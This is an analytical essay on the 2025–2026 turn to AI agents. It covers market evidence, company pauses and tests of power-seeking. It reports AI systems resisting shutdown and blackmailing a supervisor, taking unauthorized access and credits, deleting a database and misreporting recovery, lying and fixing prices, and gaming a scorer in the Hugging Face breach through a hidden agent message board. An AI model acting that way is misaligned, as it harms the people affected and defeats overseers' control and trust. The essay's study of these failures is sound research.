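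This market will be harder to follow in future because companies are combining their chat and agent products. Anthropic began merging Cowork with its chat application in September 2026, so that users can go from a question to a long task in one conversation. In December, OpenAI extended Dots, a personal agent that can use a computer and watch for price changes, to Plus subscribers, as Sostav's *Число пользователей с платной подпиской на ChatGPT превысило 100 млн* reports. ChatGPT had over 100 million paying subscribers by then, but that total doesn't show how many pay mostly for an agent or never use one.

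Demand for agents that run errands in a browser looked weak in 2025. Those agents were much less reliable than the ones available a year later, so people may have disliked the product's quality rather than the idea of delegating errands. Wider access to Dots will be a better test of demand if OpenAI reports how many people keep using it.

People still use the assistant for questions and advice. OpenAI's study of ChatGPT use found that the share of messages unrelated to work rose from 53% to 73% in the year to June 2025 (Palazzolo and Holmes, *The Secrets OpenAI Revealed About ChatGPT*). *What ChatGPT Users Want* breaks the messages down by purpose, with practical guidance at 28.8% and looking for information at 24.4%. At work, people mostly asked for help with writing, usually to edit, critique or translate text they already had.

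Someone who asks ChatGPT what a medical term means has what she wanted once she reads the answer, and an agent would have nothing further to do. Gwern's argument that directions are only a substitute for reaching the destination doesn't apply to such requests. ChatGPT's 1.2 billion users therefore aren't evidence that people prefer assistants to agents for work that either could do. Many of their requests, such as translating a paragraph, are close to the bounded services Drexler described in 2019.

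## Company conduct and the case for fashion or competition

Sales figures show that people bought agents, but not why so many companies began building and promoting them. Agents may have become good enough to sell, the word "agent" may have become fashionable, or companies may have feared falling behind their rivals, and each explanation predicts different conduct.

| Explanation | What companies do | What happens next | What would count against it |
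|---|---|---|---|
| Capability | Sell agents for jobs that agents can do | Buyers keep using them | Launches come before the ability, and users leave |
| Fashion | Put the label on products that don't choose their own steps | Buyers drop their projects | Buyers keep paying for agents when something cheaper would do |
| Competition | Release products or delegate work despite known risks | They slow down only if rivals do | They stop at a real cost while rivals carry on |

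More than one explanation can be true. A company might rush out a useful product because it fears a rival, then exaggerate what the product does. Capability is probably the main explanation for coding agents, because measurements showed they could do substantial tasks when they launched and developers kept buying them. Fashion and competition may explain more of the rest of the market.

### Agent washing

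The research and consulting firm Gartner (2025) uses the term "agent washing" for cases where companies rebrand chatbots, assistants and older automation software as agents, although the products lack substantial agentic capabilities. In June 2025 it estimated that only about 130 of the thousands of companies claiming to sell agents actually did. It also predicted that organizations would cancel over 40% of agent projects by the end of 2027 because of rising costs, unclear value or poor risk controls.

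Gartner, the consultancy making these claims, sells advice on the problem it describes. It didn't explain how it counted the vendors or arrived at 40%. The only data in its announcement comes from a January 2025 poll of 3,412 people at a webinar, 61% of whom said their organization had invested in agents. Most of those investments were conservative, and the poll doesn't cover cancellations.

Even if the forecast cancellations happen, they won't establish that fashion was the cause. A company that starts ten cheap pilots and keeps the six that work has cancelled 40% of its projects, and it may have made good decisions throughout. Cancellations would support the fashion explanation if they fell mostly on products that were agents in name only, or on jobs that a fixed workflow did just as well.

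Gartner's forecasts also depend on what counts as an agent. In the June announcement, it expected 33% of business applications to include agentic AI by 2028. Two months later, Gartner (2025) predicted that up to 40% would include "task-specific agents" by 2026. The second forecast is higher and earlier, probably because the category is looser. Gartner now said that assistants become agents when they gain task specialization, although its example, a system that detects and responds to cyberattacks, acts without waiting for a user.

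The fixed sequences that Pan and colleagues found in most of their case studies are better evidence that calling these systems agents overstated what they did. The teams weren't necessarily misleading anyone by using the term. This kind of fashion is compatible with Drexler's forecast, since the companies were building bounded services under a more exciting name.

### The year agents were to join the workforce

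Executives at AI companies encouraged much larger expectations. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, predicted that the first agents might "join the workforce" in 2025 and make a real difference to what companies produced. Kevin Weil, OpenAI's chief product officer, said ChatGPT would begin doing things in the real world, such as filling out online forms and booking restaurants. He later promised, "We're going to be able to do that, no question." Cal Newport's New Yorker article, excerpted in RealClearBooks' *Why A.I. Didn’t Transform Our Lives in 2025* (2025), opens with both forecasts.

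A year after Altman's prediction, Newport concluded in *Why Didn’t AI “Join the Workforce” in 2025?* that none of it had come true. In one of his examples, ChatGPT agent spent 14 minutes failing to select a value from a drop-down menu on a real estate website. He also quoted OpenAI co-founder Andrej Karpathy, who complained of "overpredictions" and thought "Decade of the Agent" would be more accurate.

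Newport is right about errands, and the loss of most of ChatGPT agent's users supports him. He is less convincing about programming, because he treats Claude Code and Codex as achievements of "previous years" that had made the industry optimistic, when both launched in 2025. Altman's forecast was partly right. He predicted only the first working agents, and coding agents did lead developers to write more code, though they had a much smaller effect on finished software. Weil's forecast was at least a year early.

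Newport also reports the AI sceptic Gary Marcus's view that the technology behind these agents would never deliver what companies had promised. By July 2026, the best agents scored above 85% on short computer tasks, so "never" already looks too strong for some of the errands, but these agents still failed most of the longer tasks. Fashion therefore explains the size and timing of the promises better than it explains the products, many of which improved after the year they were supposed to succeed.

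### Meta's reorganization

Meta acted on similar expectations in May 2026, when it laid off about 10% of its workforce and moved roughly 7,000 employees to AI-focused teams, partly to benefit from AI-assisted work. At an internal meeting on July 2, chief executive Mark Zuckerberg admitted that agent development over the previous four months "hasn't really accelerated in the way that we expected". Reuters heard a recording of the meeting, and Aaj TV carried its report as *Meta's Zuckerberg says AI agent tech progressing slower than expected* (2026).

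Zuckerberg said that when planning began in January and February, executives were "super optimistic" about tools such as Claude Code. His "top people" also worried that Meta wouldn't adapt fast enough. All three explanations fit this account: a capable product impressed the executives, they expected more from it than it delivered, and they acted before they knew how far it would improve because they feared being slow.

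Zuckerberg's remark is weaker evidence that Meta was following a fashion than it first seems. He was comparing progress with his own expectations, so agents may still have been improving quickly. Slow progress was also a convenient explanation for a reorganization that had gone badly. Meta didn't abandon its plans, and he expected more significant benefits within three to six months. Disappointment that lasted beyond that period would be better evidence.

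### A promise to pause that depends on rivals

Anthropic has said that competition affects its safety commitments. GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* explains that the company promised in earlier versions of its Responsible Scaling Policy to pause development and deployment if it couldn't put adequate protections in place before its models reached the next level of capability. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), which took effect on February 24, replaced that promise with narrower ones.

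The company's reason was a collective action problem. If one developer paused while others continued without strong protections, it argued, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace". Anthropic conceded that this hadn't happened yet. Semafor reports that an Anthropic executive told TIME it made no sense to make unilateral commitments "if competitors are blazing ahead".

Anthropic now commits to delay in two situations. The first is when it has a highly capable model, or soon will, and has clear evidence that no competitor is close. It will then delay as needed until it can make a strong case that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it no longer believes it has a significant lead. The second is when it has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model can make the same case. It will then delay until its own protections are at least as good as theirs. Neither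 commitment applies in a close race with one careless rival, where competitive pressure would be greatest.

The argument for this gap depends on how a pause would affect the rival. Suppose a pause removes 1 percentage point of catastrophic risk from Anthropic's models but lets a careless company take the lead, which adds 2 points. The pause then makes the world less safe. If the careless company would have taken the same risks anyway, the added risk is zero and Anthropic should pause. Anthropic has a commercial interest in believing the first case. It could still be right, but outsiders have no good way to check the figures.

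Anthropic's policy is strong evidence that competition influences how a leading company makes commitments about AI development. It is only indirect evidence about the turn to agents, because Anthropic would face the same problem if it sold only chatbots. Anthropic clarified in April that it remained free to pause even where the policy didn't require it.

### The pauses of 2026

That summer, OpenAI and Anthropic both stopped some of their work after agents gained unauthorized access to outside computer systems during tests. On August 7, OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) announced that the company couldn't rule out critical cyber capabilities in Astra, an unreleased model. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) suggested that this could be the first time a leading AI company had committed to slowing one of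 its own models over cyber concerns.

Eleven days later, OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) disclosed a two-week pause in reinforcement learning on the latest models intended for release. The company was also holding back its largest planned reinforcement learning run. It said the new security work had brought "great cost and delays to frontier research", and it estimated that monitoring a model added roughly 20% to the computing needed to run it. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026), published on September 1, reported that the large run had restarted on August 28 and that the company planned to release Astra soon.

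Nolan (2026) reports that Anthropic paused training of unreleased models for several weeks, though the company told Axios that the pauses covered only some training environments. Axios' *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (2026) adds that the company moved about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy work, while product teams stopped developing new features. The response therefore set back the company's commercial work as well as its research.

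The Associated Press reported that OpenAI had also paused training of its latest models in September and would resume only when it was confident in additional safeguards. On September 28, Reuters relayed a Wall Street Journal report that OpenAI had shelved the planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra, which hadn't reliably stayed within its authorized scope in internal tests.

These decisions contradict the strongest version of the competition explanation, in which companies train and release models whatever the risk. They are consistent with a weaker version, because the summer pauses were short and partial and probably overlapped, so neither company gave its main rival much time to get ahead. Shelving GPT-6.1 Astra is better evidence of restraint because it meant giving up a launch. But customers don't want an agent that exceeds its authority, so caution and commercial interest favoured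 the same choice.

The incidents also don't show that the companies knowingly released dangerous models. Anthropic says its pre-release audits found no sign of misalignment as severe as the incidents revealed. Competition could still have contributed to the incidents by making companies train and release models faster than they improved their tests.

### Calls for a coordinated slowdown

In September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for AI companies to improve their models more slowly (*We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei, 2026). He warned that commercial incentives could drive a "race to the bottom" and proposed independent evaluators inside each company, then coordination among companies in democratic countries, and finally a global agreement. The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development* quotes his hope that slowing down might allow "an extra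 year or two" for work on alignment. That would be far more time than the pauses that summer had provided.

Altman agreed and promised to admit evaluators too, and Elon Musk wrote "Dario is right." Outlook India's *Why AI’s Frontier Leaders Are Warning About The Race They Started* notes that neither man endorsed the whole plan and that Anthropic was preparing to sell shares to the public. Alberto's *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* reports that some critics saw the essay as marketing before the share sale and that President Trump rejected a slowdown.

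The essay is evidence that at least one company's leader takes the risks seriously, but it also supports the competition explanation. If Anthropic thought it could slow down alone without losing influence, it would have less need to ask its rivals to slow down too. Amodei's request for coordination follows from the same reasoning as the February policy.

Amodei was still asking for legislation two months later. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) sets out principles for new laws and describes voluntary steps that Anthropic has taken towards them. It also claims that Anthropic has often given up revenue or "substantial chunks of our commercial lead" for its mission. In *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Zvi agrees that the company sometimes makes sacrifices to do the right thing, but says that at other times it doesn't. He adds that Anthropic's own race towards superintelligence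 encourages others to race. Meanwhile, OpenAI kept widening access to its agents, including Dots.

### Who directs AI research

Drexler claims that competition gives people little reason to hand strategic decisions to AI systems. AI research is a good place to test this claim because AI companies have capable agents, strong rivals and much to gain from speed.

In a September 2026 post on measuring the pace of AI development, Anthropic reported that Claude "leads" 26% of the company's AI research and development work, up from under 1% in February. People supervised this work, and Anthropic used its own models to produce the ratings behind these figures. When OpenAI announced its automated research intern the same month, it wrote that "people still set our research priorities".

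The two statements are compatible if Claude leads the execution of projects that people have chosen. If managers decide to make training cheaper and assign computing power to the project, an agent might choose the experiments, write the code and drop the ideas that fail. It would be taking over strategy only if it could decide that cheaper training no longer mattered and move the computing power to another goal. Anthropic's 26% figure doesn't show where its projects fall between these cases, because "leading" a project could include choosing its question. It also doesn't show how often the people supervising Claude use their power to overrule it.

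The pauses are clearer evidence for Drexler. Executives decided to stop training, hold back a large run and shelve a model, all strategic decisions by his criteria. OpenAI also describes a monitoring system in which automated investigators look for dangerous behaviour and alert staff to the most serious cases. Staff are expected to pause the activity if they can't establish within 30 minutes that such an alert is false. People set the policy in advance and machines help them apply it quickly, much as in Drexler's example of nuclear strategy.

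People could lose practical control even if they still make the final decision. OpenAI expects models to "soon drive most security work, including defending against other models". In its February policy, Anthropic says AI systems might produce much of the research behind its risk assessments, and warns that they might manipulate the evidence. A committee that relies on such assessments still decides whether to pause, but the systems it is judging may have shaped the evidence it uses.

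More proposals also leave less time for each decision. If a research committee has 40 hours a month to consider 100 proposals, it can spend 24 minutes on each. If agents produce 1,000 proposals, it has 2.4 minutes for each. The committee could save time by using another model to make a shortlist, but that would hand part of the choice to the model.

Drexler expected leaders to keep their authority "absent high confidence" that AI systems would consistently make choices people wanted. The companies lacked that confidence in 2026, and the agents Kirgis and colleagues tested were still poor at open-ended research. People therefore had good reasons to keep setting priorities, whatever their rivals did. This makes the period an easy test of Drexler's claim about authority, which it passed. The claim will face a harder test if agents choose research directions better than managers do and a company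 that lets them choose starts to pull ahead of its rivals.

### What conduct can show about motives

A company's response to a public incident is weak evidence of its motives. Suppose an observer thinks a company is equally likely to care mainly about safety or mainly about its reputation, and expects the first kind of company to pause after an incident 90% of the time and the second kind 70%. Seeing a pause should raise the observer's confidence that the company cares mainly about safety from 50% to only about 56% (0.9 / 1.6).

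Now suppose the company cancels a release because of an internal test that outsiders don't know about. If a company concerned with safety would do this 60% of the time and one concerned with reputation 15%, the same observer should become 80% confident that the company is concerned with safety (0.6 / 0.75). All these probabilities are invented, but they show why a costly decision is more informative when made without public pressure. Anthropic's summer pause and OpenAI's two-week pause are closer to the first case. The shelving of GPT-6.1 Astra is closer to the second, although by then OpenAI was under heavy scrutiny and could expect leaks.

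Buyers' motives are no easier to infer. The software company that set out to double its merged pull requests could have bought the same tools whether it trusted the measured gains, was following a fashion or feared its competitors. Internal records of the options managers rejected would be better evidence. A long pause in training by one leading company while its closest rival continued would also be better evidence, because it would show that the first company was willing to lose ground.

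## Laboratory tests of power-seeking by agents

Instrumental convergence is a reason to worry that a model might not stop when an executive decides to pause it. Bostrom lists five things that would help an agent pursue almost any long-term goal: staying in existence, keeping the goal unchanged, becoming more intelligent, developing better technology and acquiring resources. Since 2025, researchers have put agents in simulated offices and computer systems to see whether they seek these things.

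### What a bounded task rules out

In section 19 of his report, Drexler uses another of Bostrom's theses, the orthogonality thesis, to limit this one. It holds that more or less any level of intelligence can go with any final goal. A superintelligent system could therefore have a goal as limited as translating one sentence, for which none of the five pursuits would be worthwhile.

Drexler expected the same tendencies in the economy as a whole and called them "tropisms". People keep paying for useful software, so it survives and gains resources. Competing companies improve the technology through many separate, time-limited projects. No single system has to plan any of this. A test of one agent can't detect a tropism, so even perfect results in the experiments below wouldn't show that an economy full of AI services was safe.

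Philosophers have questioned the thesis for other reasons. *Investigating the role of agency in AI x-risk* uses Dmitri Gallow's distinction between claiming that power would help with many goals and claiming that agents will pursue it. Thorstad (2026), in *Revisiting the shutdown problem*, points out that an agent may also have goals that conflict with survival, such as respecting people's preferences, so its behaviour depends on how it weighs those goals against survival. Tarsney (2025), in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, argues that convergence is more likely to predict behaviour when agents have a chance of near-absolute power. None of the experiments described here offered that chance.

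Drexler's argument also has a gap, because it does not rule out an agent resisting shutdown halfway through a job. A bounded task gives a system no reason to survive after the task ends, but it does give the system a reason to keep running until then, and Section 19 excludes only "longer-term" pursuits. The experiments therefore have to show whether an agent resisted shutdown to finish its task or to keep running afterward.

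### Blackmail at a fictional company

In Anthropic's *Agentic Misalignment* (2025), a model handled email at a fictional company. The messages revealed that a supervisor planned to shut the model down at 5 p.m. and was having an affair. As Thorstad recounts, Claude threatened to expose the affair unless the supervisor cancelled the shutdown. Claude Opus 4 used blackmail in up to 96% of runs, according to Anthropic's *Teaching Claude why*. News Ghana's *Advanced AI Systems Display Self Preservation Tendencies* describes a more extreme scenario, in which an executive was trapped in a server room with oxygen running out. The models cancelled the emergency alert about 60% of the time on average.

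Most versions of the blackmail test gave the model an open-ended goal, typically to advance American industrial competitiveness. Some models blackmailed the supervisor when they faced replacement, even if the company's plans didn't conflict with their goal, but they didn't do so when they faced neither replacement nor a conflict.

The runs with only a threat of replacement are the best evidence in this study for something like self-preservation, but the scenario was contrived. It had a secret, a deadline and a single way out, like the plot of a thriller, and the model may have been continuing the story. However, Claude Opus 4 blackmailed the supervisor in about 55% of the runs where it stated in its reasoning that the situation was real, and in only about 6.5% of those where it stated that it was in a test. One might expect the reverse if it had been playing a part. This evidence isn't conclusive,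 because a model's stated reasoning isn't a reliable record of what caused its behaviour.

Anthropic reports that every Claude model since Haiku 4.5 has had a perfect score on this evaluation. It first trained models on artificial scenarios similar to the test, which brought Claude Sonnet 4.5's blackmail rate close to zero. But Sonnet 4.5 still misbehaved much more often than Opus 4.5 and later models in situations far from its training. Anthropic then found that training on a small set of chats in which the model advises a user about an ethical dilemma also cut the rate to zero, even though the chats involved no tools and no threat to the model.

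A perfect score on a famous test is still weak evidence of how an agent will behave in unfamiliar situations. In a 2026 follow-up, Anthropic tested agents in other simulated workplaces and found them altering records, hiding a code change, mislabelling a transcript and coaching a person who was acting for them. The company was searching for failures, so these cases show that agents can behave this way but not how often they do.

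Section 11.6 predicts that optimizing a system for its task will remove behaviour the task doesn't need. Anthropic's results show that training can remove blackmail, but the company did this by teaching ethical judgement, so the results don't show that pressure for efficiency would have had the same effect.

### Shutdown in the middle of a maths test

Jeremy Schlatter and colleagues at Palisade Research, an AI safety organization, ran a simpler experiment with a clearly bounded task. They asked 13 models to solve a list of maths problems. Partway through, the models received a message saying that their next request for a problem would shut them down. According to Thorstad, the three most capable models, OpenAI's o3 and GPT-5 and xAI's Grok 4, avoided the shutdown and answered further problems in 88% to 95% of runs.

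These models initially had no instruction about whether to prioritize finishing the problems or accepting shutdown. Adding an instruction to allow shutdown reduced resistance to 0% for GPT-5 and 2% for o3, but only to 72% for Grok 4. Grok 4 still resisted 67% of the time when told to accept shutdown even if its work was unfinished, but only 2% of the time when told that this instruction took priority over everything else.

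A team at Google DeepMind reduced the rate of shutdown resistance to zero in three leading models by also explaining how to carry out the shutdown. The rate stayed at zero when the team told the models that a more capable system would replace them. In another version, the shutdown came after the models had finished the problems, and they complied every time. As Drexler's argument predicts for a bounded task, the models resisted only when shutdown would stop them from finishing.

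Two of Palisade's results fit this explanation less well. TRT World's *Advanced AI models show “survival-like” behaviours, researchers warn* reports that models resisted more often when told they would "never run again". Whether a model will run again has no bearing on a maths problem, since any shutdown would have interrupted the work. *The Law of Stop* (2026) notes that resistance also rose when Palisade moved the command to allow shutdown into the system prompt, the standing instructions that rank above a user's message. If models were merely unsure which instruction had priority, resistance should have fallen. Some models may have a slight preference for survival, but this experiment is too sensitive to wording to measure it.

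Thorstad also objects that the models couldn't cause serious harm in this test, that it was a single task, and that most of the remaining resistance came from Grok 4 once the instructions were clear. He thinks the results for the other 12 models could count as evidence against widespread resistance. That seems fair when the instructions are clear, but users often leave out instructions about unlikely events, and without them the three strongest models nearly always kept going.

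The result makes Drexler's argument less reassuring in practice but doesn't refute it. Someone who notices an agent doing damage needs to stop it before it finishes. *The Law of Stop* points out that a model's output does nothing until software executes it, so developers can build the off switch into that software instead of relying on an instruction to the model.

A 2026 University of California study would be harder to reconcile with section 19. It found that models acted to preserve other models, a behaviour the researchers call "peer preservation". Fortune (2026) reports their suggestions that models may have learned a protective instinct from human writing, or may have a general aversion to harming other agents. Saving another model usually does nothing for the task at hand. Peer preservation would also undermine Drexler's plan to have AI systems check one another, since a checker that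 protects its peers may not report them. However, the behaviour could be imitation of human stories about loyalty.

### Shortcuts in ordinary work

Researchers responded to complaints about contrived scenarios by testing agents on routine jobs. *SysAdmin* (Azarm, Wei and Nambiar, 2026) had seven models administer a sandboxed Linux system. Each run had ten tasks in one continuous conversation, so a model could learn from earlier failures or leave something behind for later tasks. The researchers counted an action as power-seeking if it went beyond what the task required, such as taking extra permissions while creating a user account. In one of the four conditions, the instructions said the model would be terminated if it passed fewer than 70% of its tests.

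Across 2,800 tasks, models' estimated rates of power-seeking ranged from 0% to about 5%. Other problems, including reward hacking and resistance to changes in the model's goal, were more pronounced. Language models judged the transcripts, and the researchers used human labels to correct the judges' errors. In a separate check, the researchers explicitly told models to seek power, and the judges caught every case. The judges could therefore recognize flagrant power-seeking, but they may have missed subtler cases.

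*Instrumental Choices* (Wiedermann-Möller, Dung and Andriushchenko, 2026) did more to establish why agents misbehave. Its seven office-like tasks each have an approved procedure and a shortcut. In one, an agent has to keep a cloud service running despite a budget shortfall, and can either ask for more money or take credits from another team without the required approval. Ten models attempted every task three times under each of eight conditions, for a total of 1,680 runs. The scoring relied mainly on changes in the simulated system, so it didn't depend on a judge's reading of the model's motives.

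Models took a shortcut in 86 runs (5.1%). The counts in the table were calculated from the total and the differences between conditions that the study reports.

| Condition | Runs with a shortcut, out of 210 | Rate |
|---|---:|---:|
| Shortcut forbidden, approved route open | 4 | 1.9% |
| Same, with monitoring | 6 | 2.9% |
| Same, with a vague policy | 14 | 6.7% |
| Same, with critical stakes | 4 | 1.9% |
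| Same, with critical stakes and existential framing | 3 | 1.4% |
| Shortcut permitted and useful | 17 | 8.1% |
| Shortcut permitted but useless | 1 | 0.5% |
| Shortcut forbidden, approved route blocked | 37 | 17.6% |

The agents took shortcuts mainly when these helped with the task. When a shortcut was made useless and permission was held constant, the agents almost never took it. A model that sought resources for their own sake would have had a reason to take the shortcut anyway. Dramatic language about the stakes made little difference, which suggests that these results depend less on role-play than those of the blackmail test.

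Wiedermann-Möller and colleagues also reviewed the transcripts and found that in 83 of the 86 cases the agent took a shortcut to complete the task. In 74 of those, it had tried the approved route first. When one budget task had no approved solution, GLM-5.1 took 500 credits from another team and wrote that the finance department would sort it out later. GPT-5.5 reported the shortfall and left the task unfinished.

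The experiment supports Drexler's view that systems with bounded tasks don't pursue power for its own sake, but it also shows why a bounded task isn't enough to make an agent safe. The agent that took someone else's credits did so because they helped with its task, even though that task was small and had a definite end. Drexler's remedy is to penalize side effects during training. The experiment doesn't show whether the developers of these models had tried that.

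Two Gemini models accounted for 57 of the 86 cases, while Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.5 had none. Zero cases in 168 runs is compatible with a true rate of about 2%, and at that rate a company running such an agent 1,000 times a day could see about 20 violations daily. In a small follow-up with the Gemini models on three of the blocked tasks, shortcuts fell from 13 of 18 runs to 4 when the instructions included a policy reminder. Giving the agents an approved way to report the obstacle, which a company can do cheaply, had the same effect.

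Models may also behave well because they recognize a test. Reviewers found only 11 clear signs of such recognition in the 1,680 transcripts, ten of them in runs without a shortcut. In one transcript, Gemini wrote that violating the policy would mean failing "an alignment test". Models could recognize a test without mentioning it, so the true number may be higher. If it is, the low rates understate how often agents would misbehave in real use. But recognition can also make results look worse, as when a model treats a shutdown warning as part of a puzzle it is supposed to solve. Realistic tasks reduce both problems, though these tasks were short and had no real users.

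### Agents told to make money

Drexler considered a money-maximizer unpleasantly realistic, but none of these office tasks involves one. Elsewhere in his report, he warned that broad knowledge, though safe enough in a translation system, could create enormous risks in an autonomous corporation that maximized profit without constraint. The closest experiments put an agent in charge of a vending machine.

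*Vending-Bench* (Backlund and Petersson, 2025) tests whether agents can stay coherent over long periods while running a simulated vending machine. The agent orders stock, sets prices and pays a daily fee. Each step is simple, but performance often deteriorated as a run went on. The best model in the original tests, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, turned $500 into about $2,200 on average, compared with $844 for the one person who tried, but its results varied widely. In one run it mistakenly concluded that the business had failed and tried to report the continuing daily fee to the FBI.

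In Project Vend, Anthropic and Andon Labs had Claude Sonnet 3.7 run a small shop in Anthropic's San Francisco office for about a month in 2025. The shop lost money, partly because the model sold metal cubes below cost and let employees talk it into discounts. In a second phase, with newer models and better tools, the shop mostly stopped losing money. Anthropic attributed much of the improvement to procedures that made the agent check costs and delivery times before quoting a price. A buyer who wanted profit therefore had a reason to add fixed steps, as the production teams that Pan and colleagues interviewed did.

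Neither shop was dangerous, because the agents were bad at business, but later models were better. *AutoVend* (2026) describes two extensions of the benchmark: Vending-Bench 2, which lasts a simulated year, and an Arena in which several agents each run a competing machine. In February 2026, Andon Labs reported that Claude Opus 4.6 had finished the year with about $8,000 on average, a record at the time. The company also reported that the model had lied to suppliers, promised a customer a refund that it never sent, and persuaded its competitors in the Arena to fix prices.

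In this test, more money was always better, but nothing after the last day counted, so the agent had no reason to secure its existence beyond that day. The misconduct served the assigned goal, and the instructions invited it by telling the agent to do whatever it took to maximize its bank balance. The model also sometimes referred to the situation as a simulation, and lying to an imaginary customer may be closer to bluffing in a game than to fraud. These are good reasons not to infer that the same model would cheat real customers, though they are less reassuring if an owner gives a similar instruction to an agent with a real bank account.

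The price-fixing also bears on Drexler's claim that developers can easily prevent collusion. He wrote that collusion is easier among a few similar actors who make repeated decisions and can observe one another's moves. The Arena has most of these features, and so do many real markets. To prevent collusion, he proposed using many diverse systems that keep no memory between problems and know little about one another's circumstances. A developer can impose these conditions on a panel of AI advisers, but not on competing shops, because each owner chooses their own agent and wants it to remember what rivals charge.

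An agent's final bank balance doesn't show how it earned the money. *AutoVend* notes that newer evaluations trace gains and losses to particular actions. Researchers could use that method to compare two agents running the same business, one with strict rules against lying and price-fixing and one without. Better instructions might be enough to solve the problem if the agent with strict rules earned nearly as much as the other. If it earned much less, owners would have a financial motive to leave the rules vague.

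## Incidents with deployed and tested agents

By 2026 agents had damaged real systems, in addition to harmless misbehavior in simulations such as lying to a supplier. The incidents had different causes, so they are evidence about different theories. An agent may make a mistake, exceed its authority to get a job done, or exploit the measure of success instead of doing the job, which is called reward hacking. It may also pursue resources or survival for their own sake, as the strongest version of instrumental convergence would predict.

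| Kind of failure | Documented case | Setting | What it supports |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary task error | Replit's agent deletes a customer's database, 2025 | Deployed product | Approval before dangerous steps; neither side of the debate about AGI agents |
| Action beyond the authorized scope | Claude models breach three organizations, 2026 | Systems under test | A narrow instrumental convergence, in which agents seek access that helps with the task |
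| Reward hacking | OpenAI's agents breach Hugging Face, 2026 | Systems under test | Drexler's condition that the objective must count side effects |
| Resources or survival for their own sake | No clear incident; the "peer preservation" experiments come closest | Laboratory | Would support the broad version of instrumental convergence |

These kinds of incident overlap, because an agent that cheats on a test often exceeds its authority along the way. One way to separate them is by what the agent stood to gain. A mistake gains it nothing, while unauthorized access may help it finish a job and a reward hack may earn it a score. Only the last kind of behaviour would make sense without a task to complete.

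### A deleted database

In July 2025, Jason Lemkin, founder of the software-business community SaaStr, was building an application with Replit's coding agent. According to his posts at the time, the agent deleted his live database after he had told it to make no further changes. It also wrongly told him that he couldn't restore the data. Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, called the deletion unacceptable, and the company moved to separate development databases from live ones.

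This incident is better described as ordinary error than as an action beyond the agent's authority. The agent disobeyed an instruction, but it already had access to the database, and deleting the records neither advanced its task nor gained it anything. Deleting customer records is rare and can do serious harm, so requiring approval first is worth the delay. A separate test database limits the damage whatever the cause of the mistake.

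### How the Hugging Face breach began

According to OpenAI's technical report, the largest documented incident began on May 8, 2026, when an agent in a training run had to complete a spreadsheet using linked files that it couldn't reach. It tried to get internet access through an internal service that supplied agents with software packages. The attempt failed but left a file behind. Four days later, an agent that lacked a file about proteins used the same service to leave a note asking other agents to upload it. Agents in separate runs found such notes and added their own, using the package service as a message board.

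OpenAI had several chances to intervene. By about May 26, an internal team had noticed the messages and some forbidden internet access. On June 27, a security alert led staff to an evaluation whose agents were using the message board, but the on-call team advised that the evaluation didn't need to stop. Heavy use by agents crashed the package service on July 4. OpenAI took it offline, fixed the faults it had found and resumed cyber evaluations on July 7. The leaders responsible for incident response still didn't understand the significance of the message board. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) says the company missed the signs and failed to act on them. That is a fair description of May and June. In July OpenAI did act, but it mistook the problem for a conventional security fault.

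The evaluation, called ExploitGym, asks a model to exploit a specified flaw in a program and retrieve a hidden string, or "flag", as proof. OpenAI ran it with some safeguards off to measure the models' full abilities. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, reconstructed what happened from about 1,300 transcripts and more than 70,000 messages and files. Wijk and Cotra work at METR, and Greenblatt works at Redwood Research, an AI safety organization. They attribute about 95% of the agents involved to an internal research model and the rest to GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI sells to the public. OpenAI had trained the research model to be persistent and to work with other agents, and never intended to release it.

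OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents, which were supposed to work in isolation. On July 8, an agent that had concluded its task was impossible started a new message board with a post asking for ideas. Roughly 1,200 agents eventually used the board. On July 10, an agent found working login credentials for Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, and shared them there. About 700 agents took part in the break-in, which began the next day. By OpenAI's account, they ran their own commands on 41 of Hugging Face's production servers and downloaded four private code repositories. Hugging Face shut them out on July 13.

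### What the agents were after

Fortune (2026) reported in July that the agents had searched Hugging Face's datasets for solutions that would let them pass the test, and OpenAI's August report gives a similar account. Wijk and colleagues, however, concluded that the agents' main aim was to understand the scorer, the program that graded the test.

Within hours of starting the message board, agents had worked out how to produce the correct flag for any task. They had also read the paper describing ExploitGym, and inferred from it that the scorer would examine their transcripts and fail any agent that hadn't used the intended flaw. They broke into Hugging Face's systems largely to find clues about how to fool this check. OpenAI hadn't set up such a check, so the agents could have passed by submitting the flags they already had.

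Wijk and colleagues had a model label the reasoning of 100 agents that joined during the busiest hour. Of these, 97 showed interest in the scorer, 89 in solutions or other agents' records, and 66 in shared infrastructure or credentials. When the model picked one primary motive for each agent, it chose the scorer for about 60% and solutions or records for about 30%. The investigators didn't check these labels closely, and the categories are hard to separate. The disagreement with OpenAI is therefore partly about emphasis, and the breach is a reward hack under either motive. OpenAI's summary calls the agents' actions "misaligned with the goals of their assigned tasks". The actions were consistent with trying to get a passing score, but not with demonstrating the skill OpenAI meant to measure.

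The 66 agents interested in infrastructure or credentials seem to be only weak evidence for the fourth kind of failure. Some gathered access with only a vague hope that it would prove useful, but the access mostly served the shared effort to cheat, and the agents showed little attachment to survival. Several volunteered for experiments that could end their own runs or ruin their chances of passing, so that others could learn from the result. One was told to proceed only if it would accept "permadeath". Many of these volunteers thought the scorer would disqualify them anyway, and some gave in to pressure from other agents, so the sacrifices were smaller than they sound. Even so, they are hard to reconcile with a drive for self-preservation or a general instinct to preserve other agents.

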